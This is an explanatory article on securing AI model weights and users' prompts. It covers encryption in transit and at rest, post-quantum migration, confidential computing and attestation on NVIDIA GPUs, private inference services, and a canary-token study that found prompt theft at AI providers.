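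None of this stops an attacker who hijacks a program that is allowed to decrypt. The job that loads a checkpoint has the readable weights in memory, and so does every server that answers users' questions. Training outside a TEE also produces readable weights, which may sit in the company's storage before anyone makes an encrypted copy. If the company wants to keep even its own staff away from the weights, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying the readable copy once the encrypted one is in place.

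### Data on the move

Weights and datasets also move between machines. Most services protect their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web pages. The two sides exchange public values that let each compute the same secret key, but an eavesdropper can't compute the key from those values. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and both sides encrypt the rest of the traffic with the shared key, often using AES-GCM. In mutual TLS, the client must present a certificate too. The fine-tuning job presents the certificate from its workload identity to the checkpoint store, which can then confirm which job is connecting before it accepts any data.

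As with a chatbot's website, this encryption may end before the data reaches the service. Many companies put a small proxy in front of each service to handle mutual TLS, and traffic between the proxy and the service is often unencrypted.

Links between data centres run through miles of cable that the company can't watch. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had been collecting traffic from links between Google's data centres, much of it unencrypted. Large cloud providers now generally encrypt these links. One common method is MACsec, which encrypts traffic between two neighbouring network devices. Each device along the route decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the next, so MACsec protects against someone who taps the cable but not someone who controls a router. If the training job encrypts a checkpoint before sending it, neither the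 routers nor the storage system can read it. This is the closest that stored weights come to end-to-end encryption, where the endpoints are the job that writes the checkpoint and the program that later loads it.

Inside the cluster, connections to storage and the KMS can use standard TLS, but the links between GPUs usually carry unencrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those links out of their design. In large training runs, GPUs often send one another parts of the weights at every step. Unless the network cards encrypt this traffic, someone who tapped the right links could collect the whole model without opening a checkpoint.

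### Harvest now, decrypt later

A thief can also copy ciphertext today and wait for a way to read it. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA says adversaries are already doing it.

The main worry has been that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that have protected most internet connections. AES is much safer. The best known quantum attack at most halves its effective key length, so a 256-bit key would still be as strong as a 128-bit key is now, which is too strong to break. A checkpoint encrypted with AES-256, with its data key wrapped by another AES-256 key, should therefore remain secure against quantum attacks.

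The weak point is the transfer of the data key from the KMS to the program that needs it. A thief who has copied the encrypted checkpoint and recorded the TLS connection that carried its data key could decrypt the weights without breaking AES, by breaking the public-key exchange at the start of the recording and recovering the data key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the KMS also encrypts the data key with a temporary public key from the TEE, but if that encryption uses RSA or an elliptic curve, an advance that breaks the key exchange could break it too.

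The harm from harvesting encrypted data depends on how long attackers must wait to decrypt it. If the wait is ten or fifteen years, harvesting threatens training data and users' conversations far more than it threatens weights. A leading model loses much of its commercial value within a few years as competitors catch up, while medical conversations can embarrass or endanger someone for decades.

### The rush to replace public-key cryptography

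The wait began to look shorter in December 2026. The NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted faster upgrades. The next day, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre's chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

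As of December 4, no government had named the affected algorithms. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda thinks they are 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most TLS connections that have not yet moved to newer methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the NSA told operators to look for these curves in their systems but did not list RSA or a larger curve, P-384. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with long keys, which weakens the inference considerably. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has heard from a reliable source that one of the 256-bit curves, P-256, is broken. To cryptographers, "broken" can mean only that an attack takes less work than it should, and such an attack may still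 be extremely expensive.

If Valsorda is right, someone with enough money may be able to read recorded connections much sooner than expected, without a quantum computer. A thief who recorded a transfer of model weights could then decrypt them while they are still valuable.

The replacements are post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, Anthropic published research that slightly weakens the case for them. The company said its method was not a practical break but that it was "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). NIST (2026) assessed the research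 and said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to adopt them faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued a day earlier with Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, endorses the government's guidance and promises to help others follow it. The two-sentence statement gives no date by which the companies will finish their own migration. Google has separately set itself a target of 2029.

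Official deadlines are also some years off. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant algorithms. The order sets earlier deadlines for their most important systems, 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures, they report. Otto instead gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. The UK wants its highest-priority systems to migrate by the end of 2030. NIST plans to bring forward the dates for retiring the older algorithms, according to Soghoian.

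An AI company should start with key exchange, because every connection that still uses the old method adds to what a thief can harvest. Valsorda recommends a hybrid that combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. An attacker has to break both to get the key, so the curve still offers some protection if the doubts about lattices prove justified. The hybrid is already widely available, and Martin says about 70% of UK internet traffic has post-quantum protection.

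Signatures are harder to replace. They had seemed less urgent because a future attacker can't impersonate a server in a conversation that has already ended. But an attacker who can forge signatures could pose as the training job in mutual TLS or approve a tampered model for the registry. Upgrading most certificates isn't enough, because a machine that still accepts one vulnerable signing authority will accept forgeries in that authority's name.

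Envelope encryption makes it fairly easy to move stored files to post-quantum protection. If the company wrapped its data keys with RSA or an elliptic-curve method, it can rewrap them with a post-quantum method without re-encrypting the checkpoints. This protects against anyone who copies the files afterwards. A thief who already has a checkpoint and its old wrapped key can still attack the old wrapping, even if the company re-encrypts its own copy.

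## How can a GPU run a model that its operator cannot read?

Envelope encryption protects a model's weights until a server receives the data key and decrypts them. The decrypted weights are then in the server's memory, where an administrator of an ordinary server can copy them. A model owner who uses somebody else's machines therefore needs hardware that stops the machines' administrators from reading that memory, and a way to verify this remotely before the KMS releases the key.

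Confidential computing lets a GPU run a model that its operator cannot read. It usually combines a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU with a protected mode on the server's GPUs.

### Keeping the host out of memory

Cloud providers use a program called a hypervisor to divide each physical server into virtual machines. The hypervisor assigns physical memory to each virtual machine and can normally read and change all of it. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can save a virtual machine's memory to a file and search the file for model weights.

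A confidential virtual machine prevents the hypervisor from reading its data in memory. The two main technologies are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's works. A small security processor on the CPU chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the part of the CPU that moves data to and from the memory chips. The controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts what it reads back. The data are readable inside the CPU, which has to compute on them, but a hypervisor that reads the memory chips gets ciphertext.

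Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering with memory, because the hypervisor still decides where each page goes. It could put back an old encrypted page, and the virtual machine would decrypt and use the out-of-date data. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, and the CPU checks the table when software uses the memory. If the hypervisor has tampered with a page, the virtual machine gets an error.

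The hypervisor can still pause or shut down the virtual machine, since confidential computing does not guarantee that a service stays available. AMD's design also assumes that nobody physically attacks the running server. Asad and colleagues note that one company usually owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. The company's customers have to trust it not to attach probes to the memory, even though they don't trust its administrators.

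*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, states a more ambitious goal: devices inserted into the memory or PCIe connections should not be able to leak data. (PCIe connects a CPU to its GPUs.) But NVIDIA depends on AMD or Intel to protect the CPU's memory, and researchers have defeated that protection with such devices. A model owner should therefore expect much better protection against a remote administrator than against a determined technician in the building.

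### Protecting the GPU

A GPU normally lets the host read its memory and change its settings over PCIe. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell generation. The mode requires a CPU that supports TDX or AMD's SEV, and NVIDIA recommends the SEV-SNP version of SEV.

When a GPU starts in this mode, it sets aside most of its memory as a protected region that the host cannot read. Programs on the GPU can compute on unencrypted data inside the region, but the hardware stops them from writing results anywhere else. Only certain engines can move data out, and they encrypt it first.

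In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested how well an H100 hides its settings from the host. They read a 16 MB range of control registers, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 locations still showed a nonzero value. NVIDIA has not published what these locations do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they are harmless.

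The confidential mode also limits the management controller, through which an intruder can gain broad powers on an ordinary server. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the controller can read only basic information about the GPU's health, and the GPU disables its hardware debugging port.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Published accounts disagree on whether the confidential mode encrypts the GPU's memory. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) states that it does, while Tinfoil (2026), a confidential computing vendor, states that it does not. Gu and colleagues also write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU runs.

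Tinfoil and Gu et al. are right that the H100 and Blackwell's B200 do not encrypt their memory. These GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor, and rely on access controls to keep the host out. To read the memory directly, a thief would have to open the package and probe the tiny connections inside, which would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not claim to stop attacks this sophisticated.

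The RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell GPU, keeps its memory in separate chips. It encrypts the traffic to those chips, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025). "Encrypted GPU memory" therefore accurately describes some confidential GPUs, but not the ones that run most large models.

### Getting data across to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine also blocks the GPU from its memory, so neither side can read the other's data directly. They exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read too. Loading part of a model takes three steps:

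1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights with AES-256-GCM and puts the ciphertext in the buffer.
2. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and checks its authentication tag.
3. If the tag is correct, the GPU decrypts the weights into its protected region.

Results come back the same way. When they start up, the GPU and its driver (the software in the virtual machine that controls the GPU) agree on a secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret, for different directions and kinds of traffic. Each side numbers its nonces in order, so an old message fails the check if the host sends it again. The GPU destroys its keys whenever it resets, so a new count always comes with new keys. Restarting the count is therefore not dangerous here, though it could be for stored checkpoints.

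Gu and colleagues found that some information still leaks. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not their headers. The host can use these headers to see when the driver sends a command and sometimes to infer its type. The host may also be able to make the GPU skip or repeat commands. The time a transfer takes can reveal roughly how large it was.

None of these leaks exposed a model's weights or a user's prompts. But the researchers couldn't fully check the path that carries this data, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for running programs on its GPUs. They saw CUDA fetch the right encryption keys but had to infer much of what it did with them.

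Bounce buffers also slow down transfers, since the CPU has to encrypt and copy everything. NVIDIA plans to replace them on Blackwell with encryption built into the PCIe connection, which would let an approved GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly. The CPU and operating system must also support this. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained its first support in February 2026, while NVIDIA's 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both generations.

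### Models too large for one GPU

The H100s in that study had 80 GB of memory each, so a 2 TB model would need at least 25 of them. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect. On Hopper, the multi-GPU confidential mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine. This keeps other customers off the links, but someone who tapped them could still read the data.

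Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. The white paper described this feature in August 2025, when NVIDIA's release notes still listed support for only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. A customer later confirmed on NVIDIA's forum, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that the encryption worked on servers with eight B200s. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) lists the feature for the B200 and B300.

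| Location of the data | Protection in NVIDIA's confidential mode |
|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted |
| PCIe link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, with some readable headers |
| HBM in an H100 or B200 | Readable, but closed to the host |
| Separate memory chips of an RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted |
| NVLink between Hopper GPUs | Readable |
| NVLink between Blackwell GPUs | Encrypted |

NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

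One rack can serve a very large model, but a frontier training run needs many racks. Large training runs rely on features like GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory without going through the CPU. The confidential mode in NVIDIA's 2025 release was incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, so confidential computing with that software was much more practical for inference than for training across thousands of GPUs.

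### How the hardware proves what it is running

These protections help a model owner only if the owner can tell that they are on, because the operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it is confidential. Attestation gives the owner evidence that the protections are on, and the operator should not be able to forge it.

The evidence begins with measured boot. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the initial software, called a measurement. Software already running can measure the next program before starting it. Even a tiny change to the software gives a completely different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

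Measured boot records which software started, whether or not it was trustworthy. A separate process called secure boot blocks software without an approved signature from starting. NVIDIA's GPUs use secure boot for their firmware, so an operator can't simply install a version that copies out the weights.

The CPU puts its measurements in a report and signs it. On AMD chips, the signing key derives from secrets that AMD set in the chip during manufacturing. A chain of certificates links the key to AMD, so anyone with AMD's root certificate can check that the report came from a genuine chip. With Intel's TDX, the CPU first produces a report for use within the same machine, then a protected program called the quoting enclave checks it and signs a version for outsiders.

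The GPU produces its own report. Gu and colleagues describe how software in the confidential virtual machine checks an H100:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates that links the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
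3. It verifies the signature on the report, which contains 64 records of the GPU's firmware and settings.
4. It compares them with the values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. If one differs, the check fails.

A good CPU report and a good GPU report don't prove that the two chips are working together. A dishonest operator might connect the virtual machine to an unprotected GPU and present a report from a protected one elsewhere. The virtual machine can prevent this by requesting the report over the same encrypted session it will use to send data to the GPU.

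The remote owner then needs to know that this check took place. If the checking program is part of the measured software, an owner who recognises the CPU's measurement knows that the virtual machine will reject a bad GPU. Alternatively, the CPU's report can include the GPU's evidence, so that one signature covers both. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) does this with an Intel CPU and an H100. NVIDIA also runs a remote service that checks both sets of evidence together.

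### Releasing the key

Suppose an AI company wants to let a hospital run its model in the hospital's own data centre. The company sends the hospital encrypted weights and a program to run them, but keeps control of the KMS. It also gives the KMS a list of approved measurements. The release then works like this:

1. The hospital starts the program in a confidential virtual machine, which checks its GPUs.
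2. The KMS sends the program a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The program generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
4. It asks the CPU for a signed report that includes the challenge and the new public key, or a hash of them.
5. The KMS checks the signature, the certificates, the challenge and the measurements, along with the evidence about the GPUs.
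6. If everything is correct, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the program's public key and sends it back.
7. The program recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs through the bounce buffers.

The challenge stops the hospital from reusing a report from last month. An administrator might also forward a genuine report but ask the KMS to encrypt the data key to the administrator's own public key. Putting the public key in the report prevents this, because the KMS will use only the key in the signed report. The matching private key is inside the TEE, so the administrator can copy the reply but can't decrypt it.

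In this design, the weights are readable in both the CPU's TEE and the GPU's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which only the GPU can get the key and the CPU passes along ciphertext. That would leave much less software to trust, but NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU.

Suppose an administrator at the hospital changes the program to save the weights to a disk. The program still runs, and the CPU is still genuine, so the CPU signs a valid report. But the program's measurement has changed and is no longer on the company's list, so the KMS does not release the data key. Without the key, the modified program can save only encrypted weights.

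A public demonstration of the Weight Custody Manifest shows this rule in practice. The manifest, a proposed standard released in September 2026 by the confidential computing company OPAQUE, is a file that identifies a model's weights and lists the software and hardware conditions for unlocking them. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by an OPAQUE executive, reports that the service released a key for the approved measurement, then refused a request with a different one, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

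The demonstration tested only the decision, using synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that everything ran in one ordinary Python process. The standard's 91 public test cases also skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, which is more relevant evidence, but no one can confirm that claim from the public demonstration.

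The key service also has to be set up in advance to use a specific manifest. Otherwise the hospital could write its own manifest, approve its modified program and sign it with its own keys. This resembles the attack in which a thief edits the KMS policy before asking for the key.

### Why approved code can still leak

A valid report identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, an attested copy has it too. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over the program, the measurement stays the same, because the report describes what the hardware loaded at the start.

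Somebody therefore has to inspect the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include prespecified, audited and signed code inside the TEE. The audit should confirm that the program uses the weights only to run the model and cannot send them elsewhere. It also has to cover anything the program can load later. If an approved program downloads and runs a script without checking it, the operator can supply a malicious one without changing the original measurement.

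An auditor usually reads source code, but the hardware measures the files that the computer runs. Building the same source twice can produce different files, for example because the build tools insert the current time. An auditor whose build gives a different measurement can't tell whether the difference is harmless or comes from a hidden change.

A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets identical files. The auditor can then check that the approved measurement matches the source. OPAQUE says two independent builds of its software kit for the manifest were identical across 5,948 files. A complete system for running a model is harder to audit because it also includes an operating system and GPU software. Some of NVIDIA's software comes only as compiled files, so even a reproducible system may contain parts whose source outsiders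 can't read.

The settings matter as well as the code. NVIDIA's GPUs have a development mode called DevTools, which keeps the encryption on but exposes performance counters that an attacker could use to infer what the GPU is doing. In the ordinary confidential mode, the GPU won't accept work until the user marks it as ready, normally after attestation, whereas in DevTools mode it accepts work from the start. NVIDIA says a GPU in DevTools mode will fail attestation, but that protects only users who run the check. CPUs also have debug settings, some of which let the host read the protected memory, so the KMS should reject any report that shows debug settings turned on.

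Old versions of the software can also expose the weights. Suppose the company finds a bug in version 1 of its program and sends the hospital version 2. A dishonest administrator could run version 1 again, get the key and use the bug to steal the weights. Version 1 still produces a genuine report, so the company has to remove that version's measurement from the list. It also has to reject CPUs and GPUs with outdated firmware. Every customer must then upgrade before their next restart, so a company may be tempted to leave old versions on the list for too long.

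Removing a measurement has no effect on a program that already has the key. The Weight Custody Manifest therefore requires the program to renew its permission at set intervals. If it can't, it has to stop serving the model and wipe the key from memory. This limits how long a withdrawn version can keep running, but only if the program has a reliable clock and wipes the key properly. If an attacker has already copied the weights, the company can't take them back.

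### From one server to a cluster

Attesting one virtual machine is simpler than attesting a service that runs on hundreds. Kubernetes may start new copies of a program every few minutes, and the cloud provider often runs the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that decides where those copies go. A customer can't attest the control plane, so if it were compromised, it could try to start a malicious program next to the model.

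C8s is a design for running Kubernetes without trusting the control plane. The control plane can instruct a server to run any program, but software inside the server's TEE blocks the program unless its hash is on a signed list. A separate attested service checks each server's CPU and GPU evidence before it issues a certificate. Programs need these certificates to communicate inside the cluster, and the service releases decryption keys only to programs that pass the checks.

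This is a stricter version of the workload identities that SPIRE issues. On an ordinary server, SPIRE identifies a program using information from the operating system, so an intruder who controls the operating system can fake the program's identity. C8s bases the identity on measurements that the hardware signs. The control plane can still cause an outage by not starting programs, but it shouldn't be able to read their data.

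C8s comes from Confidential.ai, a company that sells such systems. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe a similar Kubernetes design for H100 and H200 GPUs that is now generally available. This design can use all eight GPUs in a server, but the traffic between them remains unencrypted, as in Hopper's other multi-GPU systems.

### Proving how a model was made

Attestation can also provide evidence about a model's history. A regulator might want to know that a medical model was fine-tuned only on approved records, while the developer wants to keep the model and the records secret. PAL\*M runs the fine-tuning in a TEE and measures the data that go in and the model that comes out. The CPU signs a report that links the two measurements. The regulator can then compare the dataset's measurement with the approved one without seeing the records.

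A large training dataset may not fit in the TEE's memory. The Pile, a well-known collection of training text, is over 800 GB. The training program instead reads records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order, and the operator could change a record at any time. Hashing the whole dataset once at the start would not detect later changes.

PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes so that their order doesn't matter. A simplified version would add the hashes together. The total for records A, B and C is the same as for C, A and B, but it changes if someone alters B. PAL\*M's method is much harder to cheat than addition.

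Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system with an Intel CPU and an H100 and found that it added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. They also defined measurements for pretraining, model evaluation and chat sessions. Using a program that checks security protocols, they confirmed that an attacker could not forge the reports under their assumptions, which exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

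Training in a TEE could also help with the weakness that Eclypsium demonstrated, in which an attacker changes the weights in memory and the job then signs the altered checkpoint. The GPU should block the change if the attacker controls only the host, but an attacker inside the virtual machine could still alter the weights. The report also can't reveal records that someone poisoned before the approval.

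## Can people use a cloud model without the operator reading their data?

A model owner can withhold the key to its weights until a server proves what software it has loaded. A user can protect a prompt in much the same way. The user's device checks the server's attestation, then encrypts the prompt so that only the attested software can read it. Apple, Google, Meta and several smaller companies run services that work this way. Most chatbots don't, so their users rely on the provider's promises about how it will handle their conversations.

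### Where the encryption ends

An ordinary chatbot's TLS connection ends at the provider, whose staff can read what arrives. Citing leaked internal documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. The chats could include sensitive personal information.

A private service adds a second layer of encryption inside the TLS connection. The TEE generates a pair of keys and publishes only the public one, which the user's device uses to encrypt the prompt. The machine at the end of the TLS connection removes the outer layer, but the prompt is still encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes this arrangement in Model Vault Encrypted, which the Canadian AI company launched in September 2026. Cohere never receives the TEE's private keys, so its load balancer (the machine that distributes requests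 among servers) can't read the prompts.

### One prompt and its reply

Encrypting a prompt hides its contents but not who sent it. The provider still sees the device's network address, which can link a particular household to sensitive activity, such as using a medical chatbot at 3 a.m. Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard from 2024, hides the address by sending each request through a relay, preferably one that another company runs.

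Suppose someone asks their phone whether they can take ibuprofen with lithium. Services differ in the details, but the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The phone gets the TEE's public key and attestation. It checks the signature, confirms that the key belongs to the TEE, and looks for the software's measurement in a public log. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
2. The phone generates a temporary key pair. It combines its own private key with the TEE's public key to compute a shared secret, then encrypts the question with a key derived from that secret.
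3. The phone sends the ciphertext and its temporary public key to the relay, which can see the phone's address but not the question.
4. The relay forwards the request to the provider without the phone's address. The provider's load balancer sees the relay's address and some ciphertext, and passes the request to the TEE.
5. The TEE combines its private key with the phone's public key, which gives the same shared secret. It decrypts the question and runs the model.
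6. The TEE derives a new key from the shared secret and a random number, and encrypts the answer with it. The answer returns through the relay, and the phone decrypts it.

If the relay and the provider combined their records, they could work out who used the service and when. They still couldn't read the prompts unless the TEE also failed. The relay doesn't help users who put their own name in the prompt, since the whole prompt is decrypted inside the TEE. The key exchange in step 2 often uses an elliptic curve, so an attacker could record encrypted prompts now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer, unless the service has moved to a post-quantum method.

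The provider also needs to know that a request comes from a genuine customer, but an ordinary login would reveal which one. Apple's service uses a blind signature, which lets the company sign a token without seeing it. In a simplified version, the company has a public RSA key (N, e) and a private number d. The phone picks a random token t and a random number r, and sends t·r^e mod N. The company raises this to the power d, which gives t^d·r, because raising r^e to the power d turns it back into r. The phone divides by r to get t^d, a valid signature on t. When t later arrives through the relay, the company can confirm that it signed the token, but can't tell which phone asked for it.

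Hiding the sender also makes it harder to target one person. An attacker who has broken into a few servers would want to steer a particular politician's requests to those servers, but the load balancer can't identify which requests are the politician's.

The reply needs as much protection as the prompt. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw in the "end-to-end" encryption of Venice, a company that resells access to other providers' models. The TEE encrypted each answer to a key in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrote every time. An insider at Venice, or a hacker who broke in, could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the Venice code, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw. Oblivious HTTP prevents this substitution by deriving the reply's key from the same secret as the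 prompt's key.

### The public log

The phone in the example needs a way to determine which measurements to accept. If it relied on the provider alone, the provider could write a version of the software that saves prompts and approve it for one person's phone. A public log makes this much harder to do secretly. It is a list of approved software that anyone can read and the provider can add to but not edit. The phone accepts a measurement only with proof that the log contains it.

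The phone can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the provider sends the phone the hashes needed to recompute the final one. For a log with a million entries, that takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A provider can still add malicious software to the log, but doing so leaves permanent evidence. The evidence is useful only if somebody examines the software and everyone sees the same log. A provider that keeps the only copy could show one user a different version, so it is safer for outside organisations to keep copies too.

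### Five services

Apple's Private Cloud Compute answers requests that are too demanding for a model on the user's device. According to the company's 2024 post, the servers delete each request after replying and have no remote login for administrators. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Apple originally designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers, so its users had to trust one company for nearly everything. Some requests now go to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, and for those, users also have to trust NVIDIA's hardware.

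Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for some Pixel phone features. NCC Group, a security firm Google hired to review the system, concluded that Google had done a good job of limiting the risk from outsiders and unexpected processing, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose the data. This exception matters a lot to anyone whose main worry is Google itself, but much less to someone worried about a rogue employee.

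Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users summarise unread messages or get help with writing without showing the messages to Meta. It uses confidential virtual machines and GPUs. Outside companies run the relay and keep the log of approved software.

Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who co-created the Signal messaging app. Unlike the Apple, Google and Meta services, it keeps the user's chat history. It encrypts the history with a key that comes from a passkey on the user's device, so Confer's servers can store the chats but cannot read them.

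Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted to businesses and charges nothing extra for the encryption. Each customer gets a separate deployment, so Cohere knows which company is using it, and hiding the sender's address achieves less. Intel's attestation service checks the hardware and software. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, quotes a Cohere director as saying that every inference returns an attestation report, but found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the server starts. Cohere plans to publish the source code of its serving software. Until it does, customers can confirm that a server is running the software Cohere approved, but they can't check for themselves that this software never logs a prompt.

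| Service | What outsiders can check | What it keeps | Whom users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Attestation, public log, published software | Nothing after the reply | Apple, and NVIDIA for some requests |
| Google Private AI Compute | Attestation, NCC Group's review | Nothing after the reply | Google |
| Meta Private Processing | Attestation, log kept by an outside company | Nothing after the reply | Meta's software and the chip makers |
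| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Attestation through Intel | Any stored data are encrypted | Cohere's software and the chip makers |
| Confer | Attestation, public log, published source code | Chat history, encrypted with the user's key | Confer's software and the chip makers |

### The promise to keep nothing

Many businesses rely on a contract instead of a TEE. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider agrees not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. The provider can still read them during processing, and the customer usually cannot check that it deletes them.

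ZDR can still protect data from court orders. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs in a lawsuit, and another judge upheld the order two months later. The software company Axoflow notes that the order did not affect customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had not stored their data. Deleting data after 30 days would have protected them less, since a court can order a company to stop deleting.

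The promise protects users much less if the provider breaks it or an intruder is already in its systems. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, November 2026) reports a test of both risks by the industrial security company Dragos. The researchers planted canary tokens, fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them, in about two million prompts to widely used AI services.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the method. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake credentials, including keys to an empty Amazon Web Services account. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt. The researchers could then look up the model, route and privacy setting for that prompt. They also sent slightly broken requests to learn from the error messages which companies had handled them.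 They traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system they couldn't identify.

Dragos found thieves at three companies that host models, none of which knew about the theft. In late October, one thief took every request that Dragos sent to one company during a few short periods. Those requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and the thief began trying some of them within hours. At the other two companies, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked ZDR. The three companies were also handling real customers' requests, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

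Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos therefore thinks the thief was copying requests as they arrived. If so, a promise to delete the data after processing could not have protected those keys. A prompt encrypted to a key inside a TEE would have been unreadable at that point.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace where anyone can resell access to models, sellers offered the lowest price and logged what customers typed. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand.

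Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". Someone posted one of the links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos concluded that somebody had kept the full prompt, though a saved list of links would explain this equally well.

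The Chinese developer MiniMax has admitted keeping such a list. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, summarises the company's notice of November 24. MiniMax said its security system had extracted links from some requests, including ZDR requests, and automatically opened some of them. The company found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties. It has since deleted the recorded links and turned off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed were affected.

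The canary study probably underestimates how many prompts people keep or read, because a thief who saves a prompt without using its secrets triggers no alert. But an opened link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt, and Dragos recorded large US providers fetching links too.

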